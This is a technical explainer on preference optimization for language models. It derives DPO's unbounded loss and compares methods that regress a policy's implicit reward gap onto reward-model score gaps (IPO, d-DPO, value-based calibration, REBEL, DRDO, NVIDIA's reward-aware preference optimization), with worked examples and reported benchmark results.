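# Distilling reward-model margins into offline preference optimization targets

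## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and why DPO has no stopping point

Preference optimization trains a language model to favor responses that people like better. It follows pre-training and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train on these pairs. It uses an ordinary classification loss and works offline, meaning the model learns from a fixed dataset and generates no new responses during training.

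DPO uses only the order of the two responses in each pair. It treats a pair whose rejected response has one clumsy phrase the same as a pair whose rejected response contains a threat. Some later methods keep DPO's offline setup but add the size of the difference to the training target, using scores from a separate reward model. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

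### Scores and preferences

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that the size of the difference between two responses is already known in many settings. Annotators can grade how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". For some tasks, a program can score each response individually, as when a classifier rates toxicity or a test suite runs generated code.

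No such program exists for summaries or dialogue, so developers usually train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y). They can also use a judge model, which is a general language model instructed to grade responses. With either model, the score gap, Δr, is one response's score minus the other's.

Reward models mostly learn from preference pairs, so something has to connect numbers to choices. The standard connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on their reward difference:

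```
P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to y_1, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. To fit the reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, which amounts to training a classifier to pick the winner. No finite gap makes the probability 100%, and this causes much of DPO's trouble.

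### From a reward to a policy, and back

Suppose a reward function is in hand. The usual aim is a policy π (the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses) that earns high reward without drifting far from a frozen reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

```
maximize   E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),   with y drawn from π
```

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, and β is the reward penalty per unit of divergence. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so dividing a reward by β converts it into nats.

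Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback pursues this objective by sampling responses, scoring them and updating the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start instead from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

```
π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of log[π/π_ref] − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns that average into KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities in π_r add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best policy minimizes the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r.

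Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward shows why that need not matter:

```
r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)
```

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and so share the same Z(x). Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

```
r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) = βh,   where h = log[ π_r(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x) ] − log[ π_r(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x) ]
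```

We can define h the same way for any policy π, not just π_r. It is the log-ratio gap, the change in the log-odds of y_1 over y_2 from the reference to the policy, measured in nats. The product βh is the implicit reward gap, the reward difference for which this policy would be optimal. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.2, then at β = 0.1 the optimal h is 2, which makes the better response about 7.4 times as likely as the other. At β = 1 the optimal h is 0.2, and the better response is about 1.2 times as likely.

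Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the optimal policy, so only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

### The DPO loss keeps pushing

DPO puts the implicit reward gap where the reward model's gap would stand in the classifier loss. With y_w as y_1 and y_l as y_2, the loss for one pair is

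```
L_DPO = −log σ(βh)
```

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic reinforcement learning from human feedback holds four models in memory, while DPO holds two. On a Reddit summarization task evaluated by GPT-4, Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO had a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning baseline.

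Each gradient step pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down, with a weight of β · σ(−βh). The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as h grows but never reaches zero. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the weight is 0.1 · σ(−0.1h).

| Log-ratio gap h (nats) | Implicit reward gap βh | DPO loss | Fall in loss per extra nat of h |
|---|---|---|---|
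| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.0047 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

At h = 30, the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about ten trillion. The loss still falls as h rises, so gradient descent keeps raising h. The derivation includes a KL penalty, but the loss has no term that grows with distance from the reference policy. The penalty's coefficient, β, remains only as a multiplier on h.

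DPO would have a finite stopping point if the data contained disagreement. If 80% of people prefer y_1 and the labels reflect that split, the average loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.8, which at β = 0.1 means h of about 14. Beyond that point, the gradient from the 20% of labels favoring the other response outweighs the gradient from the majority. With a single label per pair, there is no disagreement and so no finite stopping point. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use this case to explain why the KL regularization fails. A true preference of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample, and the empirical optimum then gives the losing response zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. Even with three independent labels, all three would favor y_1 about half the time.

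*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same mechanism for individual responses. In its analysis, DPO raises a response's likelihood as long as the response's true probability of winning exceeds the one implied by the current policy. A response that won its only comparison has an observed win rate of 1, which no finite h can imply.

### Optimal policies that abandon the preferred response

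A growing gap doesn't necessarily make the preferred response more likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, which can grow while both fall. If the reference policy rates two responses equally, a policy that gives y_w probability 0.5 and y_l probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ has a loss of 0.039 at β = 0.1. A policy that gives them probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³⁰ has a lower loss, 0.008, although it will almost never produce the preferred response.

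Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair, that each pair has one label, and that the policy has a free parameter for every response. The loss then splits into independent terms, one per pair, and each term approaches its minimum only as its h goes to infinity. A policy is therefore a global optimum exactly when the probability of every dispreferred response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability above zero, however small. Such a policy can assign nearly all its probability to text that appears nowhere in the dataset. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but not which policies are optimal.

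Ordinary practice comes close to these strict assumptions, since most datasets have one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also observes, from the formula alone, that a near-zero probability for y_l gives the lowest loss regardless of the probability of y_w.

The theorem establishes that bad optima exist but not that training finds them, so Fisch and colleagues analyze a toy bag-of-words policy, which draws each word independently with probability proportional to exp(θ) for that word's parameter θ. Words that occur equally often in both responses cancel out of h, so every gradient step moves the parameters only along the difference in word counts.

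A four-word vocabulary is enough to show the effect. Suppose the preferred response is "the cat sat", the dispreferred one is "the dog sat", and all four words start out equally likely, so any three-word string has probability 1/64, or about 0.016. Training raises the parameter for "cat", lowers the one for "dog" by the same amount and leaves "the" and "sat" unchanged. Once each has moved by 3, h is 6 and the loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44. The probability of "the cat sat" has dropped to about 0.002, while that of "cat cat cat" has reached 0.75. The preferred response does become slightly more likely at the very start, but Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on its probability falls at every step (provided the two responses differ in more than one word count), and that probability moves toward strings that repeat the most distinctive word. The decline is faster when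 the two responses are more alike. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because by the time the policy has learned from the clearly different pairs, it may have made the preferred responses in similar pairs less likely.

A related failure appears in real networks, where the probability of the preferred response can fall along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless because the tokens that gained probability were variants such as "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.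 In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the likelihoods of both responses fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

### A constant target for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the runaway gap to the way DPO values preference probabilities. They write a general objective that rewards a policy for some increasing function Ψ of the probability that its response wins, minus the usual KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)], which has no upper limit. Raising the win probability from 99% to 99.6% therefore adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 73%. They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets Ψ(q) = q. Because Ψ then cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty still constrains the policy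 even when every label favors the same response. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same explanation for why IPO resists over-optimization.

On a dataset of pairs, IPO becomes a regression. Each pair enters twice, once in its labelled order with a target of 1/β for h and once reversed with a target of 0. The two squared errors combine, up to a constant, into

```
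L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²
```

The original paper uses τ instead of β. At β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. DPO would push a pair at h = 30 further apart, but with this target the pair has a large error, and the gradient pulls h back down.

The simplest test has two actions, a uniform reference policy and one action that always wins. DPO's optimum gives the winner probability 1 at any β, while IPO's gives it 0.993 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast after training for 18,000 steps on three actions, with one recorded comparison for each pair. Both are small numerical examples without a language model, so they show how the two losses behave but little about text quality.

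A finite target for h still constrains only a difference, and Razin and colleagues report similar displacement when they replace DPO with IPO. The target is also measured relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy that meets its IPO target exactly can still rank a pair wrongly if the reference policy favored the loser by more than the target. For example, if the reference policy favors the loser by 8 nats, a shift of 5 nats toward the winner leaves the loser about 20 times as likely as the winner.

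The larger omission is the size of the preference. At the IPO target, the implicit reward gap βh equals one half for every pair, whether the losing response has a misplaced comma or gives dangerous advice. Fisch and colleagues therefore treat IPO as regression onto a crude reward that gives every winner 1 and every loser 0 (their version of the target is twice as large). They also show that, with a constant target, adding a label that supports a preference can shrink the learned gap. Suppose y_3 beats y_2 and y_2 beats y_1. With a target of 5 nats per pair, IPO places y_3 ahead of y_1 by 10. Adding the label that y_3 beats y_1 introduces a third target of 5 that is incompatible with the other two, and the least-squares fit reduces the lead to about 6.7.

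Gaps from a reward model avoid this conflict because they are differences between scores for single responses. The gap between y_1 and y_3 always equals the gap between y_1 and y_2 plus the gap between y_2 and y_3. The gaps are also finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is why standard reinforcement learning from human feedback often avoids DPO's overfitting, since a regularized reward model never reaches the infinite rewards implied by labels that always favor one response. Squared-error distillation replaces IPO's constant target with the score gap, and offset methods use the gap as a margin inside DPO's loss.

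## Regressing the policy's reward gap onto the score gap

Distilled DPO (d-DPO) trains a policy so that its implicit reward gap matches the score gap from a reward model. For one pair, Fisch and colleagues use the squared error

```
L_d-DPO = ( Δr − βh )²,   where Δr = r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)
```

The procedure adds some preparation to ordinary DPO:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs, or choose an existing one.
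2. Score both responses in every pair once and store the score gap.
3. Train the policy as in DPO, with the squared error in place of −log σ(βh).

Scoring a finished response is much faster than generating one, and developers can spread the scoring over many machines. They can unload the reward model from memory once scoring is done, so policy training needs the same two models as DPO.

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both Δr and h, which leaves their squared difference unchanged, so policy training needs no winner label. Any two responses can become a training example once the reward model has scored them, so the number of pairs no longer depends on the number of human comparisons. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, because it isn't needed after scoring. In DPO, the policy is also the reward model, so the two are always the same size.

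The squared error ignores any labels in the dataset. When the reward model gives the labelled loser a higher score, d-DPO moves the policy toward the loser. When the scores are equal, the target is h = 0 and the policy keeps the reference policy's odds, whereas DPO still pushes the two responses apart. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of graded responses.

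### A finite target for each pair

Suppose the reward model scores y_1 two points above y_2, and β = 0.1. The loss is zero when 0.1h = 2, so the target is h = 20. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −2β(Δr − βh), so gradient descent moves h toward 20 from either side.

| Log-ratio gap h (nats) | Implicit reward gap βh | d-DPO loss | d-DPO slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.40 | −0.050 |
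| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.012 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | +0.20 | −0.0047 |

Training starts at h = 0, where the policy equals the reference policy. At h = 30, the policy has overshot the target gap of 20 by 10 nats, so the gradient pushes log π(y_1|x) down and log π(y_2|x) up until the gap returns to 20. The DPO loss still has a negative slope at h = 30, so its gap keeps growing.

A shift of 20 nats for a two-point score difference multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 485 million. h adds up contributions from every token, so over a 200-token response the shift averages only a tenth of a nat per token. The target is Δr/β, so the scale of the scores matters as much as β. The slope also grows in proportion to the error, without limit, whereas DPO's slope never exceeds β in size. A few absurd scores can therefore dominate a batch unless developers switch to a bounded loss.

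IPO is the special case in which every labelled pair has the same score gap. When that gap is Δr = 1/2, the d-DPO loss is β² times the IPO loss.

### When the regression gives the optimal policy

Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any β above zero, a minimizer of the d-DPO loss also maximizes the KL-regularized reward. The proof makes strong assumptions: the reward is finite, the reference policy gives every possible response some probability, the data include every pair of responses to every prompt, and the minimization ranges over all possible policies. It does not assume that the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model.

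The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized reward has βh = Δr on every pair, so its d-DPO loss is zero. Any minimizer must therefore have zero error on every pair, so it gives the same odds between any two responses as the optimal policy. Since the probabilities for each prompt add up to one, the two policies are identical.

This holds for any reward used in the loss. With a faulty reward model and perfect coverage, d-DPO finds the optimal policy for the faulty reward. But a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO contains no information that the pairs lack, so why should its scores be a better target than the labels?

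Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They used a "golden" reward model to label the pairs, so they knew the true preference probabilities. They then trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy on those pairs, starting both from the same checkpoint. The trained reward model's probabilities were closer to the truth than the DPO policy's implied probabilities. The trained reward model was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses to a prompt.

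They argue that this happens because the reward model has less room to overfit. It computes a score from the network's final hidden state using one weight per hidden dimension. The implicit reward instead uses the language model's output layer, which has that many weights for every entry in the vocabulary, and sums the results over all tokens. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implicit reward model could memorize them completely, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. A reward model can therefore filter out some label noise before it reaches the policy. However, the comparison covers only models of the same size, and a reward model's systematic errors still enter the targets.

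### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

No real dataset meets the coverage condition. The theorem requires more coverage than necessary. Because score gaps add up, a chain of pairs linking all the responses would fix the odds between any two of them. But every response would still have to appear in the chain, and a typical dataset has two responses per prompt.

With a single pair, d-DPO constrains only the odds between the two responses, as DPO and IPO do. Fisch and colleagues show that, for any fixed probability of the preferred response, the dispreferred response's loss-minimizing probability under d-DPO is above zero. d-DPO therefore avoids DPO's infinite reward gap, but both probabilities can still fall toward zero together while the loss stays at zero.

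The bag-of-words policy shows that training can reach such a solution. If the reward model scores "the cat sat" 0.6 above "the dog sat", the target at β = 0.1 is 6 nats. Gradient descent reaches that target, and stops with zero loss, when "cat cat cat" has a probability of 0.75. Training would stop earlier with a smaller score gap, but nothing in the pair penalizes the repetition.

Adding a pair that contains "cat cat cat" fixes this. A sensible reward model would give that response a low score, so the policy would have a large error to correct. Because d-DPO needs no labels, adding the pair requires only generating and scoring one more response. The related methods below differ mainly in where they get their extra responses.

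### Value-based calibration: more responses per prompt

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) independently derived the same kind of regression in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* and called it value-based calibration. Their argument starts from three responses, two with nearly equal scores and one with a much higher score. A method that uses only the ranking may place the middle response closer to the best one than to its near equal, but matching the score gaps prevents this.

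They first sample 8 or 16 responses per prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and score them all. They then train on every pair among them, which makes 28 or 120 pairs per prompt. The loss for one pair is

```
L_VCB = ( βh − Δr/s(x) )²
```

Here s(x) is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. At β = 0.05, the value used in the main experiments, a score gap of 1 gives a target of 40 nats if s(x) is 0.5 and 10 nats if s(x) is 2. Dividing by s(x) stops prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training. It also discards information about how much a prompt's responses differ in quality, so a prompt whose responses are all about equally good gets targets as large as one where some are terrible. The method combines the errors across pairs with a log-sum-exp instead of an average, which gives most of the weight to the pairs with the largest errors.

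Mao and colleagues compared value-based calibration with DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO used responses sampled in the same way and ranked by the same reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, value-based calibration won more often than it lost, by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 points on Reddit summaries. When the summarization models were applied to news articles without further training, value-based calibration won 54.3% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. Two human annotators also favored it on both original tasks, in a sample of only 100 prompts.

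The authors attribute the weaker result on dialogue to the reward model, which agreed with human labels on 67.8% of dialogue pairs and 73.3% of summary pairs. This is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the results can't establish it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of score gaps, because the normalization and the log-sum-exp changed along with the target.

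### REBEL: the same regression on fresh samples

Value-based calibration samples all its responses before training. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) instead samples new ones as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy is updated to reduce the squared error. In the toy example, "cat cat cat" would be sampled once it became likely, and its low score would then reduce its probability.

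Each round's starting policy is its reference policy, so the shifts accumulate. If every regression succeeded exactly, three rounds with Δr = 2 and β = 0.1 would move a pair 60 nats from the original reference policy.

Gao and colleagues also give a version of the theorem that tolerates errors. They regard a perfect fit on every possible response as far more than supervised learning can promise. They assume only that the mean squared error is at most ε on the distribution that supplies each round's pairs. Coverage then enters as a number:

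```
C = max over x and y of  π*(y|x) / μ(y|x)
```

Here π* is any comparison policy, and μ is the distribution that supplies one response in each pair. After T rounds, at least one learned policy has an average reward no more than a constant times (√(1/T) + √(Cε)) below that of π*. If π* makes some response 500 times as likely as μ does, C is at least 500. With an error of ε = 0.01, √(Cε) is then at least 2.2, compared with 0.1 when C = 1. If μ never produces a response that π* uses, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

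Fixed pairs need broader coverage because training on them might end at any policy in the class. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive an error bound for d-DPO that contains a similar coefficient, but for the worst-covered policy in the class. REBEL samples from the current policy, so its data always cover that policy.

In the same analysis, the bound for d-DPO also grows only polynomially with the largest possible reward, while the known bound for DPO grows exponentially. When one response wins 99.9% of the time, a label gives almost no information about whether the reward gap is 7 or 10, whereas the scores give the gap directly. Viano and colleagues assume that errors in the score gaps average to zero, which a reward model with a consistent bias would violate.

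Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with iterative DPO on Reddit summaries. Iterative DPO followed the same procedure but used the scores only to decide the winner of each pair. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 55.1% of the time, compared with 47.2% for iterative DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%. Using the size of the gap thus raised the win rate by 7 to 8 points, well beyond the variation between training runs. Offline DPO reached 42.7% and 53.7%, though it trained on a different dataset.

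### DRDO: a reward head in place of the reference model

Nath and colleagues remove the reference policy altogether. Their method, direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), adds a reward head to the policy. This is a linear layer that reads the network's hidden states and outputs a score r̂. The loss for one pair is

```
L_DRDO = ( Δr − (r̂_1 − r̂_2) )² − α(1 − p_w)^γ · log[ π(y_w|x) / (1 − π(y_l|x)) ]
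```

where p_w = σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)), and α and γ are constants. The squared error looks like d-DPO's, but it compares the score gap with the output of the reward head. It trains the head and the layers beneath it without setting any target for the probabilities of the responses. The second term acts on those probabilities. It needs a winner label, and its weight shrinks as the policy grows more confident in the winner. Without π_ref in the loss, d-DPO's equivalence theorem no longer applies.

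A small model, Phi-3-Mini, was trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news articles. GPT-4o preferred DRDO's summaries to DPO's in 81% of comparisons, and to those of e-DPO, a version of d-DPO that uses several reward models, in 78%. These margins probably overstate the difference in quality, because when GPT-4o compared each method's output with human-written summaries, DRDO scored only about 1.5 points above e-DPO and about 6 above DPO.

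In a test on 40 prompts, the full method beat a version with only the squared error by 90% to 10%. This result is weak evidence about d-DPO, because d-DPO's squared error acts directly on the policy's probabilities.

### How much the regression gains over DPO

In the cleanest comparison, Gao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained on these pairs with DPO and, separately, with a single round of REBEL. In the first round the reference policy is the starting model, so REBEL is the same as d-DPO. Fisch and colleagues compared d-DPO with DPO on a dataset of helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

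Zhang and colleagues ran the most recent replication. They first used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and their golden reward model, with clean labels and with 30% or 45% of the labels flipped. They then trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in percent. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark uses a judge model to compare answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

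| Experiment | Measure | DPO | d-DPO or one round of REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| Fisch and colleagues, helpful dialogue | Wins against the starting model | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, clean labels | Average win rate, golden reward model | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30% flipped | Average win rate, golden reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
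| Zhang and colleagues, 45% flipped | Average win rate, golden reward model | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2 | 17.3 |

On clean data, the gains are small. When Fisch and colleagues compared d-DPO directly with DPO, each won 48.2% of the time. d-DPO did clearly better when they built a misleading length bias into the training data. The AlpacaEval gains also depend on the length correction. Without it, REBEL's lead shrinks to 0.2 points, and d-DPO falls slightly behind DPO on both of Zhang and colleagues' larger models. In their timings, d-DPO took 1.54 hours and DPO took 0.92.

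The advantage is clearest with 30% of the labels flipped, which fits the finding that reward models are slow to memorize noise. At 45%, the labels are close to random, so the reward model has little to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, and the results show how the theorem's two conditions interact. With clean labels, fresh samples raised the average win rate to 72.7%, compared with 64.6% for d-DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, the two methods performed about equally. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while d-DPO stayed at 37.8%. Fresh samples improve coverage, but each round can also push the policy further toward the reward model's mistakes.

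Viano and colleagues needed a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ to get good results from d-DPO, a tenth of the rate they used for most other methods. They tested it on two benchmarks, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, the best method used both the score gap and the winner label.

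## Matching preference probabilities instead of raw gaps

A bounded loss keeps a few absurd scores from dominating a batch, as they can in d-DPO. One way to get such a loss is to compare preference probabilities instead of rewards. The Bradley-Terry model converts the reward model's score gap into a probability that y_1 wins, p = σ(ηΔr), where η is a multiplier that sets the scale of the scores. The same formula converts the policy's implicit reward gap into a second probability, σ(βh). Training pulls the second toward the first by minimizing the cross-entropy

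```
L_KL = −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh),   where p = σ(ηΔr)
```

This is the DPO loss with a soft label. DPO puts full weight on y_1 winning, while L_KL puts weight p on y_1 winning and 1 − p on y_2 winning. The KL divergence between the two probabilities equals this cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on p, so both losses have the same gradient.

To find the gradient, note that the derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). With respect to βh, the first term of the loss contributes −p(1 − σ(βh)) and the second contributes (1 − p)σ(βh). When we add them, the products of p and σ(βh) cancel, leaving

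```
slope of L_KL with respect to βh = σ(βh) − σ(ηΔr)
```

The slope of the KL loss is zero when βh = ηΔr, which is also the target of the squared error. With perfect coverage and a fully flexible policy, the two losses therefore have the same solution. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the slope of the KL loss never exceeds 1 in size, while the slope of the squared error, 2(βh − ηΔr), can be arbitrarily large.

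### How the two losses treat large gaps

| Implicit reward gap βh | Target ηΔr | Slope of KL loss | Slope of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 6 | −0.498 | −12 |
| 0 | 12 | −0.500 | −24 |
| 6 | 12 | −0.0025 | −12 |
| 12 | 6 | +0.0025 | +12 |

Score gaps of 6 and 12 become probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.99999, so the KL loss barely distinguishes them. Squared error keeps the two targets 6 units apart, and its gradient is as large for a policy at 6 with a target of 12 as for a policy at 0 with a target of 6. Once the policy reaches 6, the gradient of the KL loss is almost zero, whether the target is 6, 12 or infinity. For confidently scored pairs, the KL loss is therefore nearly the same as DPO. Its target is finite, but if the policy overshoots a target of 6 and reaches 12, the gradient pulling it back is tiny.

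The difference also matters when a policy can't meet all its targets at once. Suppose it has to give the same implicit reward gap to two pairs, one with a target of 1 and the other with a target of 12. The squared error is lowest at the midpoint, 6.5. The KL loss is lowest at about 1.9, where σ(βh) equals the average of the two target probabilities. With the squared error, the pair with a target of 1 gets an implied preference of 99.8%, although the reward model's probability is only 73%.

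The KL loss is the better choice when the sizes of large gaps are unreliable, as they often are for reward models trained on preference labels. The better response wins nearly every time whether the gap is 6 or 12, so the labels provide little evidence about the gap's size and the reward model's estimate is largely extrapolation. The squared error makes more sense when large gaps are real measurements, for example when a severity scale places a dangerous answer twice as far below a good answer as a rude one. The KL loss would treat both bad answers as near-certain losers and discard the difference in severity.

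Converting scores to probabilities can also exaggerate small differences if the scores are too spread out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found this problem in online reinforcement learning with a judge model. Rewards based on the judge's preference logits saturated, so responses received nearly the maximum reward even when their quality differed only marginally or not at all. Using the judge's verdicts on a five-level scale worked better. An offline target computed from the same logits would have the same problem.

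### Nemotron-4 340B and "unlearning" good responses

NVIDIA introduced reward-aware preference optimization in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Most of the preference pairs for Nemotron-4 340B were synthetic. Several intermediate models generated the responses, and a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples ranked most of them. NVIDIA had first used a general language model as the judge, but switched because the reward model was more accurate on a benchmark of hard-to-distinguish chat responses (0.87 against 0.54).

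The developers already had a score for each response. They noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were far worse. DPO widens the gap in both cases, so the policy "unlearns" good responses merely because a slightly better one was available. They also saw the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses fall during DPO training, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another.

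The KL loss pushes less on pairs with close scores than DPO does. With a score gap of 0.2 and η = 1, the target probability is 0.55, so the initial slope is −0.05, a tenth of DPO's −0.5. The slope reaches zero when βh reaches 0.2. With a score gap of 4, the initial slope is −0.48, almost the same as DPO's.

NVIDIA first trained the model with DPO on 160,000 examples, adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses to limit the fall in their likelihood. It then ran three rounds of reward-aware preference optimization on 300,000 examples, with η = 1 and a much weaker supervised loss. Each round started from the previous checkpoint and used it as the reference policy.

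| Stage | MT-Bench (conversation) | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| Round 1 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| Round 3 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

Every score is higher after round 3 than after DPO, and the largest gain is 18 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. But no run continued DPO on the same 300,000 examples for comparison. The new rounds changed the data, the filtering and the weight of the supervised loss along with the preference loss, so the table can't show how much the score gaps contributed to the gains.

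### One family of losses

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes NVIDIA's method into a family of losses. Each loss measures the distance between βh and ηΔr, and developers choose the distance and the source of the target. The earlier *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) put DPO and IPO in one family, as a logistic and a squared function of βh, but that family covers only binary labels. The choice of target lets the newer family include methods that use scores.

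| Method | Distance | Target for βh |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | Infinity |
| cDPO | KL | log[c/(1 − c)] |
| IPO | Squared | 1/2 |
| d-DPO | Squared | Score gap |
| Nemotron-4 340B | KL | Score gap |

As the score gap grows, p approaches 1, the second term of L_KL vanishes, and the first becomes −log σ(βh), which is the DPO loss. In effect, DPO treats every winner's score as infinitely far ahead, so it has no stopping point. cDPO instead assumes that each label is correct with a fixed probability c, which gives every pair the same target, about 2.2 at c = 0.9. Like IPO, it has a finite target but does not account for how much better the winner is.

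The framework also extends to K responses per prompt. In the KL version, a softmax converts the reward model's K scores, each multiplied by η, into a probability distribution, and a second softmax does the same for the policy's K implicit rewards. Adding the same constant to every input doesn't change a softmax's output, so the unknown term β log Z(x) drops out, as it does for pairs. The loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's implicit reward is that response's probability under the policy's softmax minus its probability under the reward model's.

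Suppose four responses have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with η = 1. The reward model's probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, while the policy starts at 0.25 for each. The first step pushes up only the best response, leaves the second almost unchanged and pushes the other two down. The squared version compares each response's score with the average of the other three, which gives 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so it pushes the second response up as well.

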